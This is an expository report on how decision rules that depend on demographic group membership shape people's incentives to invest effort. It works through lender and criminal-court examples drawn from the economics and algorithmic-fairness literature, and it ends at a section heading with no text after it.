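# How People Respond to Decision Rules That Depend on Their Demographic Group

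## How people respond to a rule that judges them

Lenders, employers, colleges and courts have to make yes-or-no decisions about people on incomplete evidence. A bank sees a credit score but not the habits behind it, and an employer sees only an hour-long interview. The people being judged usually have some idea of what counts, and they act on it well before the decision. They pay down a card, finish a course, stay out of trouble, or decide that none of it is worth the effort. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) count it among the basic insights of the economics of information that an assessment can both identify the strongest performers and give people a reason to improve.

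Group membership complicates how people respond to a rule. Suppose a lender knows that loans to one ethnic group have gone bad more often than loans to another. The lender can use that fact to interpret an ambiguous credit score without disliking anyone. Economists call this statistical discrimination. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes it as using visible characteristics as a proxy for relevant characteristics that are hidden. Applicants can work this out too. If the same effort improves a person's chances less in one group than in another, fewer people in the first group will think the effort worthwhile. Some writers would let decision-makers use group membership because it is evidence. Others want decision-makers to promise beforehand to ignore it, and others want them to use it deliberately to make up for a disadvantage. All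 of them argue from roughly the same small model of behaviour.

### The parties and the evidence

The model has a decision-maker and a population of people who all want a favourable decision. Each person chooses whether to do what the decision-maker hopes to see, such as preparing for the job, becoming able to repay a loan or obeying the law. Doing so requires some sacrifice. Authors variously call this investing, complying or becoming qualified, and "desired behaviour" here covers all three. A group's base rate is the share of its members who choose the desired behaviour.

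The decision-maker sees only a signal of each person's choice, such as a test score. Scores tend to be higher for people who chose the desired behaviour, but they overlap with the scores of people who did not. A decision rule (a classifier, in machine learning) is any procedure, human or automated, that turns such a signal into a yes or a no.

Someone who knows the base rate can get more out of a signal. Write p for the base rate, f1(s) for how often people who chose the desired behaviour produce the signal s, and f0(s) for how often the others do. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability that this particular person chose the desired behaviour:

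posterior = p · f1(s) / [p · f1(s) + (1 − p) · f0(s)]

Fang and Moro stress that a firm's assessment of one worker depends on p, the share of the worker's group that has invested. The firm can therefore reach different posteriors for two people with identical scores if they belong to different groups.

A lender can apply a single threshold to everyone in two ways, and they conflict. A common signal threshold applies the same cut-off to everyone's score, so the rule is group-blind. A common posterior threshold applies the same cut-off to the posterior probability, say one half, so members of a group with a lower base rate need a higher score to reach it. This rule is group-dependent, because the same score can lead to approval in one group and rejection in the other. A lender could describe either practice as treating everyone alike.

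### Who moves first

People's choices together determine the base rate, and those choices depend on the rule people expect. So far this report has treated the base rate as a given number that the decision-maker knows.

In *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025), each person first learns privately how burdensome the desired behaviour would be for them. The decision-maker, who knows how this burden varies across the population but not what it is for any one person, then announces a rule. People choose how to behave, their choices produce signals, and the decision-maker applies the rule. Commitment means fixing and announcing a rule before people act, and keeping to it afterwards. Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. The leader can therefore consider how many people would choose the desired behaviour under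 different rules.

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) presents a model of job assignment in which employers move last. Workers first decide whether to acquire a skill. An employer then sees each worker's group and test result and decides whether to give them the better job. Employers don't commit to a rule in advance, and the worker's choice is already made when the test result arrives, so the employer considers only whether the worker is likely enough to have the skill, given its beliefs about the group. Workers respond to the standard they expect employers to apply, and in equilibrium employers' beliefs match what workers do in response to them. Pessimistic beliefs about a group can therefore be self-fulfilling. Penn and Patty call this kind of equilibrium Cournot-style, meaning that rules and behaviour are determined together and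 neither side leads.

A decision-maker that moves last takes the base rate as given, even though its own habits and everyone else's helped produce it. Understanding this would not help a single employer much. Coate and Loury point out that workers do not know which employer they will meet, so one firm that changes its standard does not change their incentives. A decision-maker that commits to a rule in advance can take its effect on behaviour into account, but must later apply the rule to people it would rather decide about differently.

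*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) argues that the realistic order of play depends on how often each side updates. A lender that revises its rule every few years in effect leads, because applicants have time to adapt to it, while one that refits its model every week follows the applicants. On this account the decision-maker can partly choose the order, and in some simple learning problems the right choice benefits both sides.

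Announcing a rule also does not ensure that people understand it. In a survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) notes that assuming full knowledge of the rule helps researchers work out what is possible, but that real people seldom have such knowledge. Several researchers have modelled partial knowledge, but no model has become standard.

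### When effort pays

Take one person who faces a known rule. A yes is worth w. If she chooses the desired behaviour she pays a cost c, and her chance of a yes is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of yeses among people in her group who chose that behaviour. If she does not, she pays nothing, and her chance is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of yeses among those who did not. Her two expected payoffs are:

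- with the desired behaviour: w · TPR − c
- without it: w · FPR

A person does better with the desired behaviour, and so chooses it, when its cost c is at most w · (TPR − FPR). The difference TPR − FPR is the incentive gap, Δ, which measures how much the desired behaviour raises the chance of a yes. If F(x) is the share of a group's members with costs of x or less, the group's base rate, meaning the share who choose the desired behaviour, is F(w · Δ).

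Coate and Loury, Penn and Patty, and *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) all use this rule with different notation. Their versions differ at most in what a person does when the two sides are exactly equal, which makes no difference when costs vary smoothly. The w stands for the stakes, meaning the size of the reward or penalty that depends on the decision. Doubling the stakes moves the line exactly as far as doubling the gap.

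Liu and colleagues assume that people estimate the two rates by looking at how others in their own group have fared, and expect the same for themselves. That is a lot of arithmetic to ask of an eighteen-year-old, and only evidence can show whether people do anything like it.

In models of crime, a "positive" decision is the unfavorable one. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) studies a court that labels people guilty or innocent, where "positive" means found guilty and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of offenders the court convicts. The gap is still TPR − FPR, because obeying the law raises a person's chance of acquittal from 1 − TPR to 1 − FPR. In this model, a person offends when the net gain from crime, divided by the penalty, is at least as large as the gap, so a wider gap means less crime.

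The same two rates are central to a well-known dispute about fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica objected to COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, because its error rates differed between black and white defendants. ProPublica wanted equal error rates, meaning the same true and false positive rates in every group. Northpointe, the company behind the program, replied that it satisfied predictive parity. For a lender, predictive parity would mean that the same share of approved applicants in every group had chosen the desired behaviour. Jung and colleagues cite the later result that, under mild conditions, no rule can meet both standards. They also point out that nearly everyone in that debate treated base rates as fixed facts about groups, whereas base rates depend partly on the rule once people respond to it.

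### Improving and gaming

The discussion so far has assumed that a person can raise her signal only by doing the thing it stands for, but there is often an easier way. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) makes the usual distinction between improvement, which raises both a person's visible features and the true attributes behind them, and gaming, which raises only the features. Podimata gives the example of an applicant who opens extra credit accounts to raise a credit score but is no more likely to repay than before. In an example from Kleinberg and Raghavan, a job candidate can either learn the material or memorise answers from the internet. Improvement and gaming can be hard to tell apart in practice. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the testing expert Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation, ranging from working more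 effectively, through coaching, to cheating.

Computer scientists came to the subject by studying how people game classifiers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which gave this line of work its name, begins with a finding that pupils do better at school when their parents own more books. If an admissions office relied on this, parents would soon buy books and leave them unread. Earlier work on spam filters had treated such contests as zero-sum, which fits admissions badly, since a good student and a good college both gain from a match. The paper instead sets up a sequential game in which one player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, can then alter his features at a cost, and does so when the cost is less than the gain from changing a rejection to an acceptance.

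Contestant compares cost and gain as before, but Jury now wants to judge him correctly by his *original* features. Nothing he does can make him more deserving, so Jury has to see past his changes. Hardt and colleagues wanted rules that would still work once published, because secrets about a classifier tend to leak. They found efficient ways to learn a nearly optimal rule for one natural family of costs, but showed that the problem is computationally intractable (NP-hard) for costs in general.

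Economists had been modeling people's decisions about whether to become qualified for decades. According to Fang and Moro, Edmund Phelps in 1972 took differences between groups as given and asked how employers would use them, while Kenneth Arrow in 1973 let workers decide whether to acquire the skill. Coate and Loury built on Arrow with a model in which workers cannot game the test and can improve their chances of passing only by becoming qualified. In the causal terms Liu and colleagues use, people in gaming models change their features but not their qualifications, whereas people in investment models change their qualifications, which in turn changes their features.

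Later papers combine the two lines of research. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, proved that designing a classifier to encourage improvement requires solving a nontrivial causal inference problem, because a feature can go along with good outcomes even if changing it does nothing. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, model gaming and improvement together. They assume that people who raise their score then succeed at the same rate as people who already had that score. With a single score, the most accurate threshold then lies between the one that is best when people don't react and the stricter one that is best when people only game. The assumption seems optimistic for people who raise their score by, for example, buying books they never read.

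Gaming matters most when it is harder for some groups than for others. The simplest case doesn't include gaming, and neither does the lending example that follows, where applicants can improve their signals only by preparing.

### A lender with noisy evidence

This invented example resembles a stylised one in Liu and colleagues, where loan applicants who acquire the means to repay, for instance by holding down a steady job, always repay, and the rest always default. Signals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for applicants who prepared in this way and on 0 for those who did not, so the two distributions overlap a lot. A loan is worth 1 to any applicant. The lender gains 1 on a prepared borrower and loses 1 on any other, so it profits on average when the posterior probability that the applicant prepared is above one half. It approves the loan when that probability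 is at least one half.

The two groups differ only in the cost of preparing, which is spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 in group A and from 0 to 1 in group B. If the lender could see preparation directly, the gap would be 1 and everybody would prepare, since nobody's cost exceeds the value of the loan. Any problems that follow therefore start with the noise in the signal.

Suppose the lender believes that a share p of some group has prepared. For these two curves the ratio f1(s)/f0(s) works out as e^(s − 0.5). The posterior reaches one half when p · e^(s − 0.5) equals 1 − p, and taking logarithms gives the signal threshold:

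threshold = 0.5 + ln((1 − p)/p)

At p = 0.5 the logarithm is zero and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold rises as the lender's estimate of the share of the group that prepared falls. If the lender believes that half of the group prepared, an applicant with a signal of 1 has a 62% posterior probability of having prepared, and she gets the loan. If the lender believes that a fifth of the group prepared, the same signal gives a posterior of 29%, and the lender rejects her.

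| Believed base rate | Signal threshold | Yes to prepared applicants | Yes to unprepared applicants | Gap (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.89 | 19% | 3% | 0.158 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 69% | 31% | 0.383 |
| 0.8 | −0.89 | 97% | 81% | 0.158 |

The lender in the top row is strict and the one in the bottom row approves nearly everybody, yet both give applicants exactly the same reason to prepare. With the strict lender, preparation only slightly raises a very low chance of approval. The lenient lender already approves unprepared applicants four times out of five, so preparation can't add much. If the belief falls further, to 5%, the threshold rises to 3.44, fewer than one in a hundred prepared applicants gets a loan, and the gap in approval rates between prepared and unprepared applicants shrinks to 0.007.

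For a threshold t, the gap is the area under a standard bell curve between t − 1 and t. It is largest at t = 0.5, where that interval is centered on the curve's peak. Coate and Loury show that the gap also rises and then falls for signal distributions other than bell curves, as long as higher signals always point more strongly to preparation. Raising the threshold slightly changes a yes to a no for the people right at it. In a pool with equal numbers of prepared and unprepared people, the gap widens while most of the people at the threshold are unprepared, and narrows past the point where the two curves cross, because most of them are then prepared.

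A profit-seeking lender has no particular reason to choose the threshold that best rewards preparation. Its own threshold matches that one here, when p is one half, only because of these payoffs. If the lender lost 3 on a bad loan, its threshold at that belief would rise to 1.60 and the gap would fall to 0.22, while the one that best rewards preparation would stay at 0.5.

The gap also determines the base rates. If the lender applies the threshold of 0.5 to everyone, a person prepares when preparation costs at most 0.383. That is 0.383/0.6, or 64%, of people in group A and 38% in group B. Error rates are then equal across the groups, but predictive parity fails because 80% of borrowers from group A have prepared, compared with 58% from group B. The lender's belief that half of each group prepares is wrong for both groups. If the lender had committed to the threshold, it must keep lending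 at a loss to group B applicants with a signal of 0.6, only about 41% of whom have prepared. Otherwise, it will revise its beliefs about each group, and applicants will revise their plans in response.

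## The case for using group membership

People who favour using group membership think the lender in the example should reject group B applicants it expects to lose money on, even if their signals are above the common threshold of 0.5. The lender knows each applicant's group and roughly how often members of that group prepare, and supporters see no merit in ignoring this information. By the same reasoning, the lender should approve a group A applicant whose signal is slightly below 0.5.

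### One threshold for the posterior

Suppose that people have already made their choices and nothing the lender does can change them. The lender gains g on each loan to someone who prepared and loses l on each loan to someone who did not. If q is the posterior for one applicant, lending to her brings in, on average,

q · g − (1 − q) · l

Refusing her brings in nothing, so lending pays when

q ≥ l / (g + l)

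In the example g and l are both 1, and the cut-off is one half. If a bad loan cost 3, it would be three quarters. The applicant's group does not appear on the right-hand side, so the same posterior threshold is best for everyone. The lender's total is just the sum over applicants, and no other rule based on the same evidence can earn more. Group membership comes in through q, which depends on the base rate p. Rewriting the condition with Bayes' rule gives the test that the lender applies to the signal itself:

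f1(s) / f0(s) ≥ (l / g) · (1 − p) / p

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved the equivalent result for courts deciding whom to detain before trial. They count the violent crimes that detention prevents and subtract a fixed cost c for each person detained. The best rule detains every defendant whose estimated risk of violent crime is at least c, regardless of race. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, assign benefits to correct decisions and costs to wrong ones, and also arrive at a single cut-off. For example, if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, the court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%. Corbett-Davies and Goel also defend the single cut-off as fair because equally risky people get the same decision.

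Other fairness standards require the court to use different risk cut-offs for different races. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects using records ProPublica had compiled on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Every rule they compared detains 30% of defendants. Compared with a single threshold for everyone, a rule that detains equal shares of black and white defendants raises violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and 17% of the people it detains are low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would release. For a rule that equalizes false positive rates, the figures are 7% and 14%. However, the single threshold detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

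These estimates support using the same risk cut-off for everyone. They give much weaker support for including race in a risk model, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues left race out of theirs and found that adding it did not improve the predictions. The researchers also take each defendant's conduct as given, and they call their measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out a rule's long-term effects.

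### What a group-blind rule throws away

The better evidence for using group membership concerns sex. Women in many places reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates the risk for women. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, fewer than half of the women who scored seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. A court that applied one cut-off to these scores would detain some women while releasing riskier men. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted the state's use of separate tools for men and women on the ground that it made the scores more accurate.

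Medicine offers a similar case. The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, uses the example of a doctor deciding whom to screen for diabetes based on age, body mass index and race. It cites work finding that including race, though controversial, makes the risk estimates more precise and more equitable. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, by Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), goes further and argues that doctors should use race, like any other predictor, whenever it changes the probability of illness.

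A decision-maker who wants to help a disadvantaged group can still give a model all the available information, including group membership. In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) argue that a concern for equity should change only the decision made with the model's prediction, for instance through a lower cut-off for one group, because hiding group membership from the model may throw away useful information. In their example, that information favours the group that suffered discrimination. If judges release black defendants only when their risk is unusually low, the black defendants they release will be safer than the white ones. A model trained on released defendants will learn this, but only if its inputs include race or something correlated with it.

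Decision-makers can also discriminate by ignoring information. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that looks only at an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. Its risk estimates may be right on average for each neighbourhood and for each race within it, but the bank still turns away creditworthy minority applicants who live in poor areas. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue more generally that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off.

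Whether a blind rule harms a group depends on whether knowing group membership would make predictions about its members more or less favorable. Blindness hurts women in Broward County because they reoffend less often than their other characteristics would predict. In the lender example, it helps group B, whose members prepare less often than group A's, and hurts group A. The argument that using group membership protects people therefore works for women facing a risk score but not for group B, and anyone relying on it has to check the base rates first.

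### Recorded group data and detection

Openly recorded group data can also make discrimination easier to catch. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) model a regulator facing many firms, some of which prefer not to hire from a disadvantaged group. The regulator can only ban firms from using particular characteristics. When recruiters are human, each characteristic it permits helps unprejudiced firms predict productivity but also gives prejudiced firms another pretext for screening people out.

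If firms hire by algorithm and must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can see which characteristics predict productivity and can hold firms with the same prediction problem to the same rule. Discrimination then falls to zero in the model, even though firms may use any characteristic that predicts productivity. Without disclosure, the usual restrictions become necessary again. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue more broadly in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms, with the right safeguards, can make it far easier to tell whether discrimination has occurred.

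This supports collecting group data more than it supports using the data to make decisions. A regulator can use the records to check a lender's decisions even if the lender's rule doesn't use them. The regulation model also assumes that the groups have the same average productivity once a firm knows their other characteristics. Group membership adds no information in that case, but it does in the lender example.

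### Specialisation

Economists have also asked whether an economy produces more when employers use group membership, and the answers Fang and Moro collect vary with the model. In the simplest version of Phelps's model, with a single kind of job, a ban on using group membership leaves total output unchanged and only moves wages between groups. If there are two kinds of job and each worker suits only one of them, group membership helps employers place people, and a ban causes more mismatches. The result can reverse when workers decide how much to train. In a model by Lundberg and Startz, employers have more trouble reading the signals of one group, so its members train less. A ban is then more efficient because it shifts training towards people for whom additional training is easier.

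The boldest efficiency claim comes from a 2004 paper by Norman, which Fang and Moro illustrate with a small example. An economy needs both complex and simple work, and its output is the square root of C × S, where C is the share of the population who are qualified and do complex work and S is the share who do simple work. In each of two equal-sized groups, half the workers can qualify at no cost and the other half at a cost of 0.1. A test gives a high score to two thirds of qualified workers and one third of unqualified workers.

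If a planner must treat the groups alike, its best plan is for everyone to train. Half the workers then do complex work and half do simple work, output is 0.5, and training costs 0.05 per head. But the workers doing simple work never use their training. The planner can use group membership to decide in advance who needs it. One group trains and does all the complex work, and the other does all the simple work without training. Output is still 0.5, and training costs half as much.

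The planner can share the gain by paying each untrained worker 0.5, and each trained worker 0.75 for a high score and nothing for a low one. The trained group is then as well off as before, and the untrained group saves its training costs. These wages add up to exactly the output. The wages printed in Fang and Moro add up to more, but the example still works with the corrected wages.

Norman's planner looks after both groups and pays the untrained one properly, which a lender or an employer has no duty to do. The result also depends on the two kinds of work complementing each other. Fang and Moro report that when they don't, the planner can reach the efficient arrangement only by transferring resources from the group it holds back to the other. They only conjecture that both groups might gain in ordinary markets with complementary work. The example also leaves out what a person loses when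 her group determines what work she does.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

The posterior threshold was derived on the assumption that people had already made their choices. Arrow dropped that assumption in 1973. In his model, as Fang and Moro present it, a firm pays a cost r to find out whether a worker is skilled. If a share p of a group is skilled, the firm has to test 1/p workers on average to find one, so competition drives a skilled worker's wage in that group to her output minus r/p. Skilled workers in a group with a low p therefore earn less than equally skilled workers in a group with a higher p. Fewer members of the low-p group then think the skill is worth acquiring, and p stays low. As a result, two groups with the same costs of learning can end up with different shares of skilled workers.

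Coate and Loury kept this mechanism but assumed that both groups get the same pay for the same job, because unequal pay for equal work is illegal and fairly easy to spot. Employers in their model discriminate in deciding who gets the better job. An employer gains x_q by giving it to a qualified worker and loses x_u by giving it to an unqualified one. The employer does best by setting the minimum test result at the point where the posterior reaches x_u / (x_q + x_u). This is the common posterior threshold derived above, with x_q and x_u in place of g and l, so these employers do exactly what the accuracy argument recommends.

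One curve gives the standard an employer sets for each belief about the share of a group that is qualified. The standard falls as the expected share rises. A second curve gives the share of the group that qualifies at each standard. This curve is hump-shaped because the incentive gap shrinks when a standard is very strict or very lenient. A belief is self-confirming where the curves cross, because the employer then sets a standard at which exactly the share it expected qualifies.

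If nobody can qualify without effort or expense, employers who believe that no one in a group is qualified will always be proved right, because they give none of its members the better job and so none of them has a reason to qualify. Coate and Loury prove that if the workers' curve rises above the employer's curve anywhere, the two cross at least twice more. The workers' curve must rise above the employer's if the better job is valuable enough to workers, or if the employer's gain from a good assignment is large enough compared with its loss from a bad one. Employers can then hold different beliefs about two identical groups and be right about both, so an observer would be wrong to attribute the resulting difference to the nature of the groups.

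Workers and employers are both better off at a crossing with a higher belief, since more workers get the better job and employers draw on a more qualified pool. So in this model the favoured group gains nothing from the other group's bad position. The model does not explain how a group got into that position. Fang and Moro note that theories of this type are better at explaining why inequality persists than how it began.

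### The lender with a posterior threshold

In the lender example the two groups do differ, because preparing costs up to 0.6 in group A and up to 1 in group B. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose posterior is at least one half. The table shows one round, in which the lender believes that the share in the first column has prepared and sets the signal threshold accordingly. The last two columns give the shares that would then prepare.

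| Lender's belief | Signal threshold | Gap (Δ) | Prepare in group A | Prepare in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.70 | 0.041 | 7% | 4% |
| 14% | 2.32 | 0.084 | 14% | 8% |
| 30% | 1.35 | 0.275 | 46% | 28% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.383 | 64% | 38% |
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.355 | 59% | 36% |
| 80% | −0.89 | 0.158 | 26% | 16% |

If the lender believes that 14% of group A are prepared, 14% will prepare, and a belief of just under 60% confirms itself in the same way. At the higher belief, the signal threshold is 0.11, and the lender approves 81% of prepared applicants and 46% of the others. The 14% equilibrium is unstable because if the belief falls slightly below it, fewer applicants prepare after each round of decisions until none do, and if the belief rises slightly above it, the share climbs. Coate and Loury call the 60% equilibrium locally stable. At a signal threshold of 0.5, 64% of group A prepare.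 If the lender starts from that share and revises its belief after each round, the share will be 55%, then 63%, then 56%, with smaller and smaller swings towards 60%.

Group B's only equilibrium is the one in which nobody prepares and nobody gets a loan. At every belief above zero, fewer people prepare than the lender expects. The group comes closest to another equilibrium when the lender believes that about a third prepare, which leads 30% to do so. If the lender starts from the 38% of group B who prepare at a signal threshold of 0.5 and revises in the same way, the share falls to 34%, 32%, 29%, 27%, 24%, 21%, 17%, 12%, 6% and then 1%.

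At that point the lender makes no mistakes about group B, since nobody in the group has prepared and it rejects everyone. About 30% of its decisions about group A are wrong, so comparing error rates would suggest that it treats group B better. However, it earns 0.30 per applicant from group A and nothing from group B, whereas a signal threshold of 0.5 for everyone would have earned it 0.33 from group A and 0.07 from group B. The rule that earns the most when behaviour is fixed earns less from both groups here, because it changes how many people prepare.

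A small difference in costs can have a large effect. If preparing cost at most 0.9 in group B instead of 1, the group would have an equilibrium in which 38% prepare. Groups with identical costs can also end up with different outcomes. If the lender starts out believing that 30% of group A and 10% of group B prepare, 60% of group A ends up preparing and none of group B does, as in Coate and Loury's model.

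Liu and colleagues extend the analysis to machine-learning models that use many features and that a firm retrains as behaviour changes. If one rule can identify qualified people perfectly in every group, then in the only equilibrium where anyone qualifies, everyone whose cost of qualifying is below the value of being accepted does so. Separate rules also work well if each group has a perfect rule. With noisy evidence, separate rules can keep a group's base rate low if it starts low, because the most profitable rule for that group alone may give its members less incentive to qualify than a shared rule would. A shared rule also reflects the other group's base rate, which can keep the standard attainable.

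### When base rates hardly respond

Defenders of the posterior threshold can accept this arithmetic and reply that it does not apply to many decisions. Qualifying for a diabetes test because of her race does not make a patient more or less likely to develop the disease, so her doctor can treat the base rate as given. Manski and colleagues extended their model to a second period, in which prevention can address the systemic causes of disease, and reached the same basic conclusions. But Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that single thresholds may not work where equilibrium effects outweigh the immediate costs and benefits, and that a bank could spread wealth better over time if it did not hold every group to the same standard.

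Jung and colleagues disagree with the accuracy argument in the case of crime, but they also argue that the choice of rule depends on whether behaviour responds to policy. They accept that a common posterior threshold is the most accurate rule if behaviour is fixed. They show that if criminal behaviour responds to policy, a court that wants to minimise crime should use a common signal threshold.

The lender example shows roughly how many people must respond to the rule before using group membership stops being more profitable. Suppose that only a tenth of group B weigh the cost of preparing against the benefit, with costs spread from 0 to 1 as before. Of the rest, two fifths always prepare and three fifths never do, whatever the lender's rule. Under a posterior threshold of one half, which uses group membership, 39.5% of the group prepare and the lender earns 0.102 per applicant from the group.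 Under a signal threshold of 0.5, which does not, 39.8% prepare and the lender earns 0.090. Using group membership earns the lender more here and barely weakens the incentive to prepare. The advantage shrinks as the share who weigh the cost grows, and it disappears when they make up about half of the group. A lender that wants to rely on the accuracy argument therefore needs to estimate how many people in each group respond to its rule. Its existing credit records may not be enough for this, because they were produced under whatever rule it used before.

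## The case for committing not to use group membership

A lender or a court can also announce, before anyone acts, that group membership will not count, and keep to that even when knowing a person's group would help it judge them. Supporters of this commitment accept that group membership is evidence, but object that using it changes how much people gain from effort. Economists first made this argument about wages.

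### One pay schedule and the cost of skill

Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, argued that barring employers from paying by group can make an economy more efficient. Their model has two groups with the same spread of ability and costs of training, but employers find one group's test results harder to interpret. In Fang and Moro's version, a worker's output is a + bX, where a is ability, X is the amount of training and b is the output each unit of training adds. Training costs cX²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last.

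Employers see a test score that equals output plus noise. They pay each worker the output they expect from her, which is a weighted average of her own score and her group's average output. The weight on her own score is

k = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

One more unit of training adds b to her expected score and k · b to her pay. The rest of her pay depends on the group average, which she cannot change on her own. She therefore trains until the next unit would cost more than k · b, which happens at X = k · b/c. Since each unit adds the full b to output, everyone trains too little, and the group with the noisier test trains least.

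Suppose b and c are both 1, and k is 0.8 in the favoured group and 0.4 in the other. Workers in the favoured group train 0.8 units and the others train 0.4. At the point where they stop, training costs 0.8 per unit in the favoured group and 0.4 in the other, though it adds the same amount per unit to output in both. If the two groups are equally large and everyone trained 0.6 units instead, total output would stay the same and the average cost of training would fall from 0.20 to 0.18. A ban on group-based pay pushes in this direction because it gives everyone the same k. The saving arises only because each additional unit of training costs more than the one before.

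A ban also has a second effect, which can cancel the first. Employers who must use one schedule choose the weight that best fits all the workers together, rather than the average of the two weights. In this example, that weight is 0.53 if pay must rise in a straight line with the score. Total training falls, and the gain from training net of its cost drops from 0.40 to 0.39 per worker. The ban does better when tests are more reliable. With weights of 1 and two thirds, the common weight is 0.8 and the net gain rises slightly, from 0.472 to 0.480. Lundberg and Startz did not claim a general result. According to Fang and Moro, they offered the model to show that using more information need not improve welfare when information is incomplete.

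### A court that wants less crime

Jung and colleagues reach a firmer conclusion in a model where the evidence is equally good for every group. A court sees each person's group and a signal s. It commits to its decision rules, which may differ by group, before anyone decides whether to offend.

Each person would get a reward ρ from committing a crime, or ω from not committing one, such as the wage from a legal job. Being found guilty reduces their payoff by κ. Only the person knows these three amounts. The amounts vary within each group, and their distribution can differ between groups, perhaps because members of one group find legal work more easily. The groups differ in no other way. In particular, the signal depends only on whether the person offended. Offenders produce the signal s with frequency f^c(s), and innocent people produce it with frequency f^i(s).

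A person offends when

ρ − κ · TPR ≥ ω − κ · FPR

which rearranges to the condition described earlier:

(ρ − ω)/κ ≥ TPR − FPR = Δ

Someone who would gain 2,000 more from a theft than from honest work, and for whom a conviction would be as bad as losing 10,000, has a ratio of 0.2. She steals if the gap Δ is 0.2 or less. Let H_g(x) be the share of group g whose ratio is at least x. The group's crime rate is H_g(Δ_g), where Δ_g is the gap the court's rule creates for that group. The model allows for people whose ratios are so low that they would never offend and people whose ratios are so high that they always would.

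The court wants as little crime as possible. With N_1 and N_2 people in the two groups, it minimises

N_1 · H_1(Δ_1) + N_2 · H_2(Δ_2)

Theorem 3.1 in the paper states that the best policy gives every group the same gap, the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The proof is short. The court sets each group's rule separately, so it can minimise each group's crime rate separately. H_g never rises as Δ_g grows, because a larger gap can only put people off. The court therefore wants the largest Δ_g it can get. If β_g(s) is the probability that it convicts a member of group g on the signal s, the gap is

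Δ_g = ∫ [f^c(s) − f^i(s)] · β_g(s) ds

Convicting on a signal s widens the gap if guilt makes s more likely than innocence does, and narrows it if innocence makes s more likely. So the court convicts when f^c(s) is at least f^i(s) and acquits otherwise. H_g does not appear in this rule, so the group's rewards, job prospects and crime rate do not affect it, and the court has no reason to treat the groups differently even though it is allowed to.

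When stronger evidence always points more clearly to guilt, the rule is a single threshold. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, describes this threshold as the point where the two signal distributions cross. Her examples use the same two bell curves as the lender example, and these cross at 0.5.

The theorem favours one particular group-blind rule, and others can be bad. A court that applied a very strict threshold to everybody would ignore group membership but, like the strict lender in the first example, create only a small gap. The court in the model also cares only about crime. With these curves, its best rule convicts 31% of innocent people, which no real criminal court could defend. A court that also weighed wrongful convictions would want a stricter threshold, and Penn shows more generally that the best rule depends on the decision-maker's goals.

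### Why a fixed trait distorts incentives

Aaron Roth, a coauthor, explained the idea in a blog post, *Can Game Theory Help Us Choose Among Fairness Constraints?* People can choose whether to commit a crime, but not which group they are born into. A group's crime rate helps a court guess who has offended, but it counts equally against the group's innocent and guilty members. A court that uses the rate convicts both more readily in the group with more crime. This makes verdicts on past crimes more accurate, but it gives people less reason to obey the law, because their choices don't affect that part of the judgment.

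Roth adds that the deterrent is weaker in the group with more crime, because its innocent members are more likely to be punished anyway. Whether this holds depends on how high a posterior the court requires to convict. Suppose a court believes that 20% of one group and 30% of another have offended, and that the signals follow the same bell curves as before. If it convicts whenever the posterior reaches 10%, its signal thresholds are −0.31 and −0.85, and the gaps are 0.28 and 0.17. The group with more crime has the weaker deterrent, as Roth expects. If the court requires a posterior of 50%, the thresholds are 1.89 and 1.35, and the gaps are 0.16 and 0.28. The group with less crime then has the weaker deterrent, because the court rarely convicts even its guilty members. A safer claim is that any threshold away from the crossing point weakens the deterrent, and that a court using group membership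 will put at least one group's threshold away from that point.

This reasoning is not specific to race or sex. Jung and colleagues advise decision-makers to rely only on information that people's own choices affect. A lender who followed this advice would also ignore where an applicant grew up, even if it predicted repayment well.

### Equal error rates without equal meaning

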